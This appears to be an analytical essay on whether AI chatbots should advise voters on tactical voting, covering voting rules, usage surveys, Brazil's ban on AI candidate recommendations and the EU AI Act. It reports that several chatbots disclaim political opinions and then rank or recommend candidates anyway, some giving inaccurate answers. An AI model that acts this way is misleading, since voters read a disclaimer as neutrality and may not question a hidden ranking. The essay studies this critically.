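# Should AI assistants advise voters on tactical voting?

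## Tactical voting and what voters ask of chatbots

Tactical voting, also called strategic voting, means casting a ballot that differs from one's true preferences to get a better outcome. Voters have long taken advice on it from parties, newspapers and friends, and some now ask chatbots. Before California's 2026 primary, which had 61 candidates for governor, Robert Siebelink, a 54-year-old Democrat from Corona, uploaded his ballot to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asked which candidates fitted his values. Once he had narrowed the choice to two Democrats, Xavier Becerra and Tom Steyer, he asked Claude how to strategize. He chose Becerra and filled out the whole ballot in less than half an hour. Jennifer Medina reported his story in The New York Times on 4 July 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran it as *Who should I vote for?*. Medina does not record what Claude answered.

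Siebelink had asked which candidates share his values and how to vote strategically. The first question depends on the candidates' platforms and records, and the second on how several million other Californians will vote and how the state counts their votes. People disagree about whether an assistant should refuse requests for strategy, answer them, or explain the situation and leave the choice to the voter.

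### How ballots become winners

Under plurality voting, which Britain uses for the House of Commons and most American states use for Congress, each voter picks one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Suppose that 40 of 100 voters pick Ash, 35 pick Birch and 25 pick Cole, and that all of Cole's supporters prefer Birch to Ash. Ash wins, though 60 of the 100 voters would rather have had Birch. The 25 sincere votes for Cole had no effect on the contest between Ash and Birch, but if six of those voters had picked Birch instead, Birch would have beaten Ash by 41 votes to 40.

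In a top-two primary, which California uses to elect its governor, all candidates compete in a first round and the two with the most votes go on to a final vote. With the same 100 voters, Ash and Birch reach the final and Birch wins it by 60 to 40, so Cole's supporters lose nothing by voting for Cole in the first round. Sincere voting is riskier when there are many candidates. If four candidates of one party take 15 per cent each and two candidates of another party take 20 per cent each, both finalists come from the party that 60 per cent of voters opposed, and the sincere votes for the other four are wasted. A voter with 61 names on the ballot therefore had some reason to ask about tactical voting.

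In single-winner ranked-choice voting, also called instant-runoff voting, voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, the last-placed candidate drops out and each of those ballots moves to the next name on it. This repeats until someone has a majority. Cole's 25 supporters can now safely rank Cole first and Birch second. When Cole drops out, their ballots move to Birch, who wins by 60 to 40.

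Ranking a favourite first can backfire when the favourite is strong enough to knock out the compromise candidate but too weak to win. Suppose instead that 39 voters rank Ash first, 33 Cole and 28 Birch, and that all of Cole's supporters put Birch second. Birch is eliminated, 15 of those ballots move to Ash and 13 to Cole, and Ash wins by 54 to 46. If just three of Cole's supporters had ranked Birch first, Cole would have been eliminated instead and Birch would have beaten Ash by 61 to 39. A ranked ballot also has no effect on the final round if every candidate the voter ranked has already been eliminated.

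Proportional representation gives parties seats in line with their share of the vote, often with a threshold below which a party gets none. In Germany the threshold is normally 5 per cent, so a sincere vote for a party that finishes on 4.9 per cent usually elects nobody. A tactical voter may abandon a small party that is sure to miss the threshold, or vote for their preferred party's likely coalition partner if it is just below the threshold. In the Netherlands a party needs only about two-thirds of 1 per cent of the vote, enough for one seat in the 150-seat chamber, so few votes are wasted this way.

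### Sincere ballots, tactical ballots and the forecast

A sincere ballot states the voter's true preferences as fully as the form allows, which means one name under plurality and a complete ranking under ranked-choice voting. A tactical ballot deliberately departs from those preferences. If Siebelink liked Becerra and Steyer equally, picking whichever had the better chance was sincere. It was tactical only if he preferred Steyer and voted for Becerra because of the odds. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows, roughly, that every reasonable voting rule for three or more candidates can give voters a reason to vote tactically.

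Compromising, the most familiar tactic, means ranking or choosing an acceptable candidate above one's favourite to stop a worse one from winning. Six of Cole's supporters could have done this under plurality, and three under ranked-choice voting.

Burying means ranking a strong rival below candidates the voter likes even less. It can help the voter under rules that award points for each place on the ballot. Under ranked-choice voting it cannot help the voter's first choice, because lower rankings are counted only after that candidate has left the count.

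The push-over tactic means ranking a weak candidate high so that a strong rival drops out early, and it is hard to carry out. In the first ranked example, where Birch beats Ash in the last round, Ash's supporters would rather Ash faced Cole. To lift Cole above Birch, 11 of them would have to put Cole first, but that would leave Ash in last place with 29 first choices, and Ash would be eliminated. The tactic is easier for supporters of a safe front-runner. In a top-two primary, they can give votes their candidate doesn't need to the weakest available opponent.

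Some voters leave candidates unranked, usually because they fear that ranking a second choice will hurt their first. That can happen under some voting rules but not under ranked-choice voting, where leaving candidates unranked usually means giving up a say in the later rounds.

All of these tactics depend on the voter's preferences, the voting rule, and a forecast of how everyone else will vote. The forecast is the hard part, and another case from Medina's article shows how much the advice depends on it. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat, photographed her Los Angeles County ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined. Taylor then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options. In the mayoral race, she wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican who briefly looked likely to finish in the top two in the primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent,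 Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a City Council member.

Whether that was good advice depended on the polls. Unless someone won outright in the first round, Pratt would miss the final only if two candidates finished ahead of him. If Bass was already safe, a voter who wanted to stop Pratt should have chosen Raman, who was then competing with him for the other place. If Bass was the one in danger, Claude's advice was right. The best vote differed between these cases even though the voter's wishes and the voting rule were the same. In the end, Bass and Raman both advanced.

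### What an assistant can do with the question

An assistant that gets Taylor's question can do four things. It can refuse. It can explain the rule by telling her that two candidates advance, and that the best way to stop Pratt is to vote for whichever acceptable candidate is closest to him in the count. It can report viability, meaning a candidate's or party's real chance of winning, reaching the next round or passing a threshold, and give her the polls with their dates and margins of error. Or it can recommend a ballot, such as a vote for Bass.

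Reporting candidates' chances of winning is closer to recommending a vote than it looks. A voter who knows which candidates she prefers and understands the voting rule can often work out the recommendation from a viability report in a few seconds. Someone who objects to chatbots recommending votes therefore has to decide whether reporting the odds is objectionable too.

Developers train the main chatbots to avoid political opinions, but Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, observes that Claude and ChatGPT often say they cannot give voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate in the same conversation. BBC journalists in Wales found similar behavior before the May 2026 election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, when they posed as voters and asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude, Gemini and Grok whom to vote for. According to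 CARE's *AI giving misleading advice on voting*, some refused at first, but all five eventually recommended someone. All five also described the Senedd's new electoral system correctly, though several got candidates or constituencies wrong.

Most of these recommendations matched a voter's views to a party or candidate, which is different from tactical advice. Chris Johnson, an Atlanta Republican who considers himself a libertarian, also wanted a match when he asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's May primary was the most libertarian. Dutch voters have for years used StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which are voting advice applications that use questionnaires to match a user's views to the positions of parties or candidates. Matching doesn't require a forecast of the result, so the best match on the ballot may have no chance of winning.

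Matching voters to parties can still go wrong. One of the BBC's invented voters was a lorry driver who rented a flat, worried about the cost of living and the health service, and did not follow politics closely. The BBC's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election* reports that ChatGPT suggested Labour or Plaid Cymru to her, while Grok suggested Reform UK. Bad tactical advice causes a different problem from a bad match, because it can persuade a voter not to back the candidate who suits them best.

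Persuasion differs from tactical advice because someone other than the voter picks the goal. The Spokesman-Review described an experiment, published in Nature, in which researchers instructed chatbots to win people over to one of the top two candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A tactical adviser is supposed to accept the voter's goal and advise only on how to achieve it. The two can overlap, though, because telling people that their favourite cannot win will change some votes without any mention of policy, and a slanted forecast produces slanted advice.

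### How many voters ask

The share of voters who consult chatbots looks large or small depending on what the pollster asked.

The best figure for the United States comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults on 12–18 October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 per cent, or some 20 million people, were using chatbots for information related to those elections. Of these, 76 per cent had looked for candidates' positions and 40 per cent had sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). The latter group is about 3 per cent of all adults, but this estimate is rough because only 427 respondents used chatbots for election information, and the margin of error for them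 was 5.7 points. Use was higher among adults under 50, at 11 per cent, than among older adults, at 4 per cent.

Polls from earlier in the year suggest both interest and unease. In May, Change Research polled 1,892 registered voters and found that 15 per cent planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March poll of 1,000 people, asked how comfortable they would be using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for. Majorities of Republicans (59 per cent), Democrats (63 per cent) and independents (67 per cent) were not comfortable.

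The Dutch figure measures intention to use chatbots. Shortly before the October 2025 parliamentary election, a consortium of Dutch universities asked 1,220 people how likely they were to ask ChatGPT or another AI chatbot for advice on political candidates, parties or election issues. *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI for election advice* (AlgoSoc, 2025) reports that 10 per cent said they were likely to, 13 per cent said maybe and 77 per cent said unlikely. Among those aged 18 to 34, 17.2 per cent said they were likely to. AlgoSoc's estimate of 1.8 million citizens is too high because it takes a tenth of the whole population, including children.

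Britain has the longest run of data. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the general election of July 2024. They found that 13 per cent had used a chatbot to research current affairs or political issues in the run-up. CARE's article describes these people as voters who sought advice on how to vote, but the survey question was about research. Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* covers a survey of 2,005 UK adults, carried out with the think tank Demos in the week before the local and devolved elections of May 2026. One in five reported using an AI chatbot or AI search service to find information about the elections, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on "unreliable"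 AI services during elections*. The two surveys asked different questions, so the rise from 13 to 20 per cent is only a loose guide to growth.

Far fewer people use a chatbot to decide how to vote. Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen surveyed 2,137 UK adults in 2026 for *How AI is shaping elections* and found that 4.5 per cent had used AI to help them decide whom to vote for in an upcoming election, while 14.1 per cent were open to doing so in future. The 4.5 per cent figure may be too high, because 93 per cent of the sample had used a chatbot at some point, against roughly 40 per cent of the 2024 sample, which suggests that the 2026 respondents were unusually at ease with the technology. However, the University of Strathclyde's *More than one in 10 voters under 25 used AI to assist Holyrood vote choice* reports a higher figure. After the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026, 7 per cent of respondents,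 and 13 per cent of those aged 16 to 24, said they had used a chatbot to help them decide whom to vote for. None of these figures separates voters who wanted to find a party that matched their views from those who, like Siebelink, wanted tactical advice.

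## The case for refusing

Since March 2026, Brazil's electoral rules have barred AI providers from recommending candidates, even to voters who ask. The arguments for the ban apply to voting advice in general, but some are stronger against tactical advice than against matching a voter with a party.

### Why turn away a voter who asks

The main worry is about the power AI assistants could have over voters. In the opinion accompanying *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) of Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE), Justice Nunes Marques wrote that the ban was meant to prevent "algorithmic interference" in how people decide their vote. The court runs elections, judges disputes about them and writes many of the rules. Its president at the time, Cármen Lúcia, had warned in January that chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of the October vote, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026).

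A handful of companies make the chatbots most people use. Voters can't vote those companies out, and a model can favour one side without anyone intending it. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, cite a survey in which 9.7 per cent of Brazilians used chatbots as a source of information. Lula won the presidency in 2022 by 1.8 percentage points. If a tenth of voters consulted chatbots and the answers moved one in ten of them from one finalist to the other, the margin would change by two points. Nobody has shown an effect of that size in Brazil, but a small effect can decide a close election. Tactical advice adds to the companies' power because telling millions of people which candidates can win affects those candidates' chances.

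Errors are also hard to see. In a note written by staff of three Brazilian civil-society groups, Boselli and Nóbrega welcome the ban partly because chatbot answers reach people privately, "without transparency or public scrutiny". If a party leaflet calls a rival hopeless, the rival can read it and reply, but only the user sees a chatbot's answer, and the user may be badly placed to judge it. Lopes (2026), in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*, reports that the campaign group Ekō found partly or wholly wrong answers in 8 to 24 per cent of cases, depending on the tool. Voters can check a claim about a candidate's health policy against the manifesto, but it is hard to tell a bad forecast from a good one before the votes are counted, and sometimes afterwards.

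There is also no way to check how a chatbot arrives at its advice. StemWijzer, the Dutch questionnaire, shows users where each party stands on each statement, so they can trace why a party came out on top. Chatbots offer nothing comparable. *Boca de IA* (2026), a study of seven chatbots by ITS Rio, a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, found no common basis for the order in which the chatbots listed candidates. Some followed the polls, and others gave no criterion.

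The last argument is that voters should choose for themselves. Crítica's *TSE cria conselho para monitorar desinformação e IA nas eleições* (2026) describes the ban's aim as keeping algorithms out of voters' free choice. The Dutch data protection authority took a similar position when it warned voters against chatbot advice before the 2025 election. Voters who already have a favourite still have a choice to make when they consider voting tactically. Before giving up that favourite to stop a worse candidate, they have to decide how much worse that candidate is and how much it matters to be counted as a supporter of a small party, and a forecast doesn't settle either question.

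### Article 28, paragraph 1-C

The court adopted Resolution 23.755 unanimously on 2 March 2026. It amends a 2019 resolution on electoral advertising, and its new paragraph 1-C of article 28 applies to companies that offer AI systems. Item I forbids them to rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties or party alliances. Item II forbids them to issue opinions, indicate an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, directly or indirectly. Both items apply "even if requested by the user", but they bind only the providers, so a newspaper, a party or a relative can still tell people how to vote.

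The resolution does not mention the *voto útil*, or "useful vote", Brazil's name for a tactical vote. In Brazilian elections for president and governor, the top two candidates meet in a second round if nobody wins more than half of the valid votes in the first. Some voters cast a useful vote to settle the election in the first round. Jair Bolsonaro's allies appealed for such votes in 2018, and Lula's did in 2022. Each man went on to lead the first round with just under half of the vote. Other voters want to influence who reaches the second round, for example by dropping a favourite in fourth place to help an acceptable candidate into the top two.

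A voter whose favourite is polling at 6 per cent might ask a chatbot which of the leading candidates to back instead. If the chatbot names one, it breaks both items of the rule, because it suggests a candidate and recommends a vote. This is true even though the voter set the goal and asked only how to achieve it, so the plain wording of the rule covers advice on tactical voting.

Explaining the two-round system seems safe, since it doesn't require naming a candidate. Polls are less clear, because although a newspaper may publish a poll registered with the electoral courts, a chatbot that lists the candidates by poll standing has arguably ranked them. The statement "Birch has the best chance of keeping Ash out of the second round" is harder still to classify, because it doesn't recommend a vote, but a judge could call it indirect favouring. ITS Rio noted in its first report that there was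 no settled case law and that the meaning of the rule's four verbs (rank, recommend, suggest and prioritise) was unclear.

### What seven chatbots did

ITS Rio first tested the chatbots in March 2026, before the resolution came into force. Its researchers opened a new free account on each of the seven tools and asked every question in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. They asked who the presidential candidates were, whom to vote for, who was the best candidate, and who would be the best president for fighting crime, for health and for the economy. They also asked who was the best candidate for governor in each of five states, and about trust in the voting system. None of the prompts asked for tactical advice or mentioned a candidate the voter wanted to stop.

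ITS Rio repeated the test in May, about two months after the rule took effect, with almost the same prompts. The average share of answers that ranked candidates had risen from 66 to 78 per cent. Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) reports that the average reached 90 per cent in the fourth round, on 2–6 July. The table gives the share for each tool.

| Tool | March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
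| Meta AI | 0 | 100 | 97 |
| ChatGPT | 82 | 91 | 94 |
| Gemini | 91 | 91 | 82 |
| Perplexity | 100 | 91 | 76 |
| Grok | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| Claude | 17 | 55 | 100 |
| DeepSeek | 73 | 36 | 85 |
| Average | 66 | 78 | 90 |

Meta AI accounts for the whole rise between March and May, so the rise does not show that the industry as a whole ignored the court. Meta AI blocked electoral questions in March but ranked candidates in every answer in May. Meta had replaced the underlying model in April, which ITS Rio suggests may explain the change. The average for the other six tools fell slightly, from 77 to 74 per cent.

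The samples are also small. The May percentages are consistent with eleven answers per tool, so one answer would move a tool's score by nine points. The July round is not directly comparable, because it covered governors' races in all 26 states and the Federal District instead of five. Questions about governors produced rankings 93 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for questions about the presidency, so adding more of them raised the average.

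The researchers counted any ordering of candidates as a forbidden ranking, whatever the criterion, and said that this was their own interpretation. They therefore included answers that listed candidates by poll standing, and answers that singled out one name or mentioned only a few without saying why. The figures also seem to include answers to the question of who was running. The 78 per cent measures how often chatbots put candidates in some order, so the share that told people how to vote must be lower.

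The examples from May show how broad the category is. Asked for the best presidential candidate, Claude declined to recommend anyone and then described the polls, naming a pollster and the month and noting that Lula and his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, were tied in a second round. Asked who would be best at fighting crime, Grok offered a "practical recommendation" that put Ronaldo Caiado first for his record as a governor and suggested Flávio Bolsonaro to voters who wanted a tougher national approach. Only Grok's answer clearly breaks the rule.

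Other tests also found open recommendations. Ekō's researchers posed as voters with different politics, and Diário da Região's *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026) reports that Grok advised the conservative to vote for Flávio Bolsonaro and the progressive to vote for Lula. A larger study covered 18,360 answers from six tools, and Panho (2026) reports in *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* that the tools suggested candidates more than six months after the ban.

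### Enforcement

The resolution sets no specific penalty for breaking paragraph 1-C. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told AFP that the court could order a daily fine, but the rule sets no amount and a company could challenge it. Providers must also draw up compliance plans with measurable indicators and deadlines. In August the court created an advisory council on disinformation and AI, due to meet monthly until the end of the year.

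On 2 September the court's unit for countering disinformation told electoral prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when people asked them to recommend candidates, according to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with ITS Rio's 90 per cent unless the two were counting different things. The court's unit may have looked for explicit endorsements, in which case a refusal followed by a list of front-runners would pass, but what Grok told Ekō's invented voters would not.

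None of these reports mentions a fine or an order against an AI company under the paragraph. Federal prosecutors knew of the problem, because they had added ITS Rio's May report to a case file. A company could reasonably have concluded from this in September 2026 that an opening disclaimer was enough.

### Europe regulates the purpose

The European Union's AI Act allows AI voting advice but may impose duties on its providers. Point 8(b) of Annex III classes an AI system as high-risk if it is "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or for influencing how people vote. It exempts tools whose output voters never see, such as software that organises a campaign's logistics. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight and meet accuracy standards. These duties would partly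 address the complaint that nobody can check the method, although the documentation goes to regulators and not to voters.

Whether a chatbot falls under point 8(b) depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider says in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A general-purpose chatbot sold for homework, coding and recipes is probably outside the category, even if some people ask it how to vote. OpenAI told AFP that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates, which supports this reading. But a company that turned the same model into a tactical-voting app would probably count as the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act gives a provider's duties to anyone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. The company might still argue that its app informs voters without influencing them, but that would be difficult to defend for a product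 that tells people which candidate to pick.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems on this list. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act's preamble lists foreseeable harm to democratic processes among these risks, so the Act still covers a large chatbot that falls outside point 8(b). But the provider initially decides how to deal with the risk, and the Act does not require a chatbot to refuse.

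A chatbot that disclaims any opinion and then ranks the candidates might break Brazil's rule, which applies to the answer itself. Because Europe's rule depends on the purpose of the product, the disclaimer would help to keep the chatbot outside the high-risk category there.

### Polls, tactics and half-refusals

Voters can often work out the tactical vote from the odds alone, so there is no good place for a ban to separate reporting polls from giving advice. Suppose first-round polls put Ash on 41 per cent, Birch on 27, Cole on 24 and Dale on 8, and a Dale supporter whose second choice is Cole asks a chatbot how things stand. Even if it gives her only those figures, she can see that voting for Cole might keep Birch out of the second round.

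A narrow ban on recommendations permits this answer, so it controls the form of the advice but doesn't keep tactical information from voters. A ban wide enough to stop the answer would also stop chatbots from repeating ordinary election news, and on ITS Rio's reading they could hardly list the candidates without risk.

The narrow ban still partly addresses the worries about hidden errors and about the voter's own task. The voter can check a poll's date and the pollster's name, and she has to work out for herself how the numbers bear on what she wants. The ban does less about private power, because the company still decides which polls she sees and which candidates it leaves out.

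That selection was visible in Brazil, where in May most tools rarely mentioned Samara Martins, Hertz Dias or Rui Costa Pimenta, all candidates of small left-wing parties with little support in the polls. A voter who asked who was best got a list already filtered by candidates' chances of winning. Perplexity, asked for the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, called Tarcísio de Freitas the strongest name and cited an 82.5 per cent chance on Polymarket, a foreign betting site. Answering a question about merit with a candidate's chances of winning is close to giving tactical advice that the voter didn't ask for.

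Even the order in which an assistant names candidates can differ from that of a neutral list. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, reports a study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institute, in which Lula appeared before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7 per cent of the answers that named both. Lula was the sitting president and led many polls, and Caparroz does not take the order as a sign of political preference. But alphabetical order, by first name or surname, would have put Bolsonaro first.

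A refusal followed by a ranking may leave voters worse off than open advice. In July, every answer Claude gave about the best candidate began with a refusal to give an opinion, then ranked the candidates anyway. Theo Araujo, a communication researcher in Amsterdam, told AFP that voters are likely to see chatbots as neutral and so read their answers less critically. An opening disclaimer could make that worse. With open advice, the voter at least knows she is getting a recommendation, and she can dispute it or ask for the reasons.

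But open advice can be very bad. When AFP's journalists asked ChatGPT about the best candidates weeks after the ban, it named Tarcísio and Romeu Zema as the "technically" best options, although Tarcísio had ruled out running for president. Claude's half-refusal in May, which named a pollster, was more useful to a voter. A half-refusal is harmful when it doesn't explain the order in which it lists candidates or leaves some out without saying so, because the voter doesn't know there is anything to question. These are judgements about the answers alone, because none of the Brazilian studies measured what voters did with them.

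A clean refusal avoids the problem. Asked in May for the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, DeepSeek said that it could not recommend anyone and told the user to compare the candidates' plans and consult the electoral courts. It was the most cautious of the seven tools that month, but by July it was ranking candidates in 85 per cent of its answers. If every tool refused as DeepSeek did in May, people who follow the polls could still work out a useful vote on their own. Those who don't would be left with a link to the electoral court, whose website lists the candidates but doesn't show who is likely to reach the second round.

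## The case for advising on request

Tactical voting is legal, and people openly recommend it when a close election has more than two candidates. British parties deliver leaflets claiming that only they can beat the sitting MP, newspapers list whom to back in which seat, and in Brazil allies of both Bolsonaro and Lula have appealed for "useful votes". Academics also give such advice. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 2025, and again before the municipal elections the following March, Poama (2025), in *Still unsure who to vote for?*, offered readers a test of whether they were really strategic voters, and some advice if they were.

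A party that tells voters its rival is hopeless wants the rival's votes. The case for letting chatbots advise is that they can instead act like an accountant or lawyer, who works towards whatever lawful aim the client brings. Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles voter, told Claude that she wanted to stop Spencer Pratt. Whether that was a good aim was for her to judge, and she needed help only with how to achieve it. If Claude had refused, she would probably have voted tactically anyway, on a worse guess about who was in danger.

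A personal adviser can also take account of how a voter feels about their second choice, which a leaflet or a poll can't. In *Who votes more strategically?*, Eggers and Vivyan (2019) give the example of Colne Valley, a constituency in northern England where the Conservatives won in 2010 and Labour came third, just behind the Liberal Democrats. A Labour supporter who liked the Liberal Democrats almost as much as Labour was best off voting for them. But one who disliked the Liberal Democrats nearly as much as the Conservatives was better off staying with Labour, which still had some chance of winning. Both would have seen the same polls, so someone had to ask how they felt about the Liberal Democrats to advise them properly.

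### Is a tactical ballot dishonest?

The complaint that tactical voters are dishonest is older than the modern theory of voting. Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proposed a rule that gives candidates points according to their place on each ballot. When critics pointed out that voters could exploit it by insincerely ranking strong rivals low, he replied that his scheme was "only intended for honest men". A century later, Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) objected to voters who turn an election into a "game of skill" (quoted in Pacuit, *Voting Theory and Fair Division*, 2012).

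*In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2008) replies that most tactical voters are sincere. (Theorists use "manipulation" to mean gaining by misreporting one's preferences, without implying trickery.) In the American presidential election of 2000, some supporters of Ralph Nader, the Green candidate, voted for the Democrat Al Gore to keep out the Republican George W. Bush. They wanted Gore to win, given that Nader couldn't, and were no more lying about their preferences than someone who prefers champagne but buys beer because champagne costs too much.

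Dowding and van Hees call this sincere manipulation and contrast it with voting for one option in order to get another. In their example of the latter, four people choose between the status quo and two reforms, Y and Z, and the status quo stands unless one option has more first places than any other. Two people put Z first, one puts Y first, and one puts the status quo first, so Z wins. But if the supporter of the status quo, who likes Z least, puts Y first instead, Y and Z tie with two votes each and the status quo stands.

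Some voting rules never require this kind of ballot. A rule is "top-monotonic" if a winning option always still wins after some voters move it to the top of their rankings, however they reorder the options below it. Dowding and van Hees prove that these are exactly the rules under which any group that can gain by manipulation can do so sincerely. One half of the proof is short. If a group can get Gore elected by some combination of insincere ballots, then under a top-monotonic rule Gore still wins when everyone in the group puts him first. Plurality is top-monotonic, because giving the winner more first choices can't make the winner lose.

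Ranked-choice voting can reward insincere votes. Suppose 47 voters rank Ash first, 27 Birch and 26 Cole. Cole is eliminated, all of Cole's supporters have Birch second, and Birch beats Ash by 53 to 47. Now suppose two of Ash's supporters rank Cole first instead. Birch is eliminated, 15 of Birch's ballots go to Ash and 12 to Cole, and Ash wins by 60 to 40. Those two voters elected Ash by voting for Cole, and no sincere ballot would have done it, since they already preferred Ash. This tactic, called push-over, is insincere in Dowding and van Hees's sense, while compromising is not, even on a ranked ballot. An assistant could therefore help with compromising but decline to help with push-overs.

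Even the push-over tactic isn't obviously wrong, though. A lie is meant to make someone believe something false, but the officials who count a secret ballot don't need to believe anything about the voter's feelings. In *|n| cheers for democracy*, MacIntyre (2002) examines typical cases of "dishonest" voting and rejects the charge of dishonesty in all but one. Łyżwa, in *Ethics of Strategic Voting in Popular Elections*, also argues that tactical voting need not be morally wrong in a popular election.

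Some philosophers think that voters may have a duty to vote tactically. *On the Moral Duties of Voters* (2024) argues that because voters together hold power over other people's rights and incomes, they should vote, tactically if need be, when they have good reason to think this will help to reduce injustice or suffering. Since a vote has an effect only in combination with others, doing this well can mean anticipating how other people will vote. On this view, an assistant that withholds a forecast makes it harder for conscientious voters to do what they should. Jason Brennan, who thinks many badly informed citizens should not vote, also allows for tactical voting. In *When Encouraging Bad Voters to Vote Badly is the Right Thing to Do* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2016), he says that voters should support what they have good grounds to think are the right ends of government, "consistent with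 strategic voting".

A tactical vote can still be painful. Poama, summarising work with Elise Roumeas, describes it as a compromise with oneself, in which the voter gives up something of moral or political value. Poama says the signs are regret, disappointment or shame, and that a voter who would feel none of these is probably just undecided. This is narrower than the usual definition, which doesn't depend on how the voter feels, but it identifies a loss that a forecast leaves out. An adviser that compares only the candidates' chances will too readily recommend a tactical vote to people who would hate casting one.

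Tactical voting can also burden some voters more than others. In *Voters’ moral burdens, political equality, and resistance to far-right populism*, Mráz (2025) treats it as a problem of political equality when voters on one side have to compromise their convictions more than those on the other because they must back a lesser evil to defend democracy. A chatbot that always tells supporters of small parties to vote tactically adds to the pressure on people who already carry most of the burden, even though it didn't create the imbalance.

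### Hidden preferences and the reward for skill

The economist Mark Satterthwaite, co-discoverer of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, raised five other objections to tactical voting in his 1973 doctoral thesis. He argued that it favours people who understand the system, wastes effort on finding out what others want, gives voters a reason to hide their preferences, makes politicians' voting records harder to interpret, and makes results depend on guesswork.

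Dowding and van Hees answer all five, with mixed success. They are convincing about politicians' records, because constituents mainly need to know how their representative voted, whatever the motive. They also point out that people can gain by hiding their preferences even when tactical voting is impossible. In a two-candidate race between Bush and Gore, Bush's supporters could pretend to back Gore so that Gore's real supporters would think he was sure to win and stay at home.

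That reply doesn't address a simpler version of the objection. Politicians, journalists and other voters treat election results as a record of what the public wants, so a small party looks weaker than it is when its supporters vote tactically. The party can lose money and candidates as a result, and it looks hopeless again at the next election. In 2000 Nader's party needed 5 per cent of the national vote to qualify for federal funding in later elections, so a Nader supporter who switched to Gore gave up a vote that counted towards that funding. This objection still holds, but it supports telling voters about these effects more than it supports refusing to advise them. A plurality ballot also records only one name, so even a sincere vote is a poor record of the voter's preferences.

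The guesswork objection, which Dowding and van Hees concede may be the strongest of the five, also holds. If voters misjudge who can win, they may abandon a candidate who had a good chance. Advice would reduce such mistakes or add to them, depending on its accuracy.

Dowding and van Hees accept that tactical voting gives informed voters an advantage, but they blame unequal information rather than tactical voting itself. They also see a benefit in tactical voting, because it gives voters who want to use their votes well a reason to learn how the system works and what their fellow citizens think.

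This is their most attractive argument, but it applies poorly to chatbots. A voter who gets a name from a chatbot and copies it onto her ballot has learned nothing about the system or about anyone else. So their argument supports tactical voting better than it supports tactical advice, unless the adviser also gives reasons. But if unequal information is the problem, free advice for everyone seems like an obvious remedy.

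### Who already votes tactically

Whether advising on request would work depends on who votes tactically now. Eggers and Vivyan studied this using survey answers from 24,923 people who voted in the British general elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015.

For each person they worked out whether a tactical vote would have helped. They used the person's ratings of the parties, from 0 to 10, as a measure of how much she wanted each to win. They then estimated the chance that each pair of candidates would tie for first place in her constituency, since a single vote matters only when the result is that close. For this they took the actual result as the most likely one and allowed for as much uncertainty as good forecasters faced before the election. A party expected to get 30 per cent, for example, would typically end up within about five points of that. From the ratings and the chances they calculated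 a "tactical voting incentive":

τ = expected value of the best vote for another candidate − expected value of a vote for the favourite

About a third of the sample had a τ above zero, which means they would do better to vote tactically than to vote for their favourite. Of these people, 38.7 per cent cast the best tactical vote, compared with 3.5 per cent of the people whom it would not have helped. The difference, about 35 points, is the study's measure of how strategically people vote. It would be 100 if everyone voted tactically when it helped them and never otherwise. Even among the tenth of voters with the most to gain, only about half voted tactically.

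The table shows the percentage in each group who cast the best tactical vote. Some differences do not match the rounded figures exactly.

| Group | When it would help | When it would not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 32 | 3 | 28 |
| 30 to 59 | 39 | 4 | 36 |
| 60 and over | 41 | 3 | 38 |
| Low income | 37 | 3 | 33 |
| Middle income | 37 | 3 | 34 |
| High income | 43 | 4 | 40 |

Older and richer voters, who already turn out more, also used their votes more effectively. Education, gender and whether people preferred Labour or the Conservatives made little difference. In Canada, a later study co-authored by Peter Loewen found that richer and better educated people vote more strategically, according to the University of Toronto's Munk School (2021).

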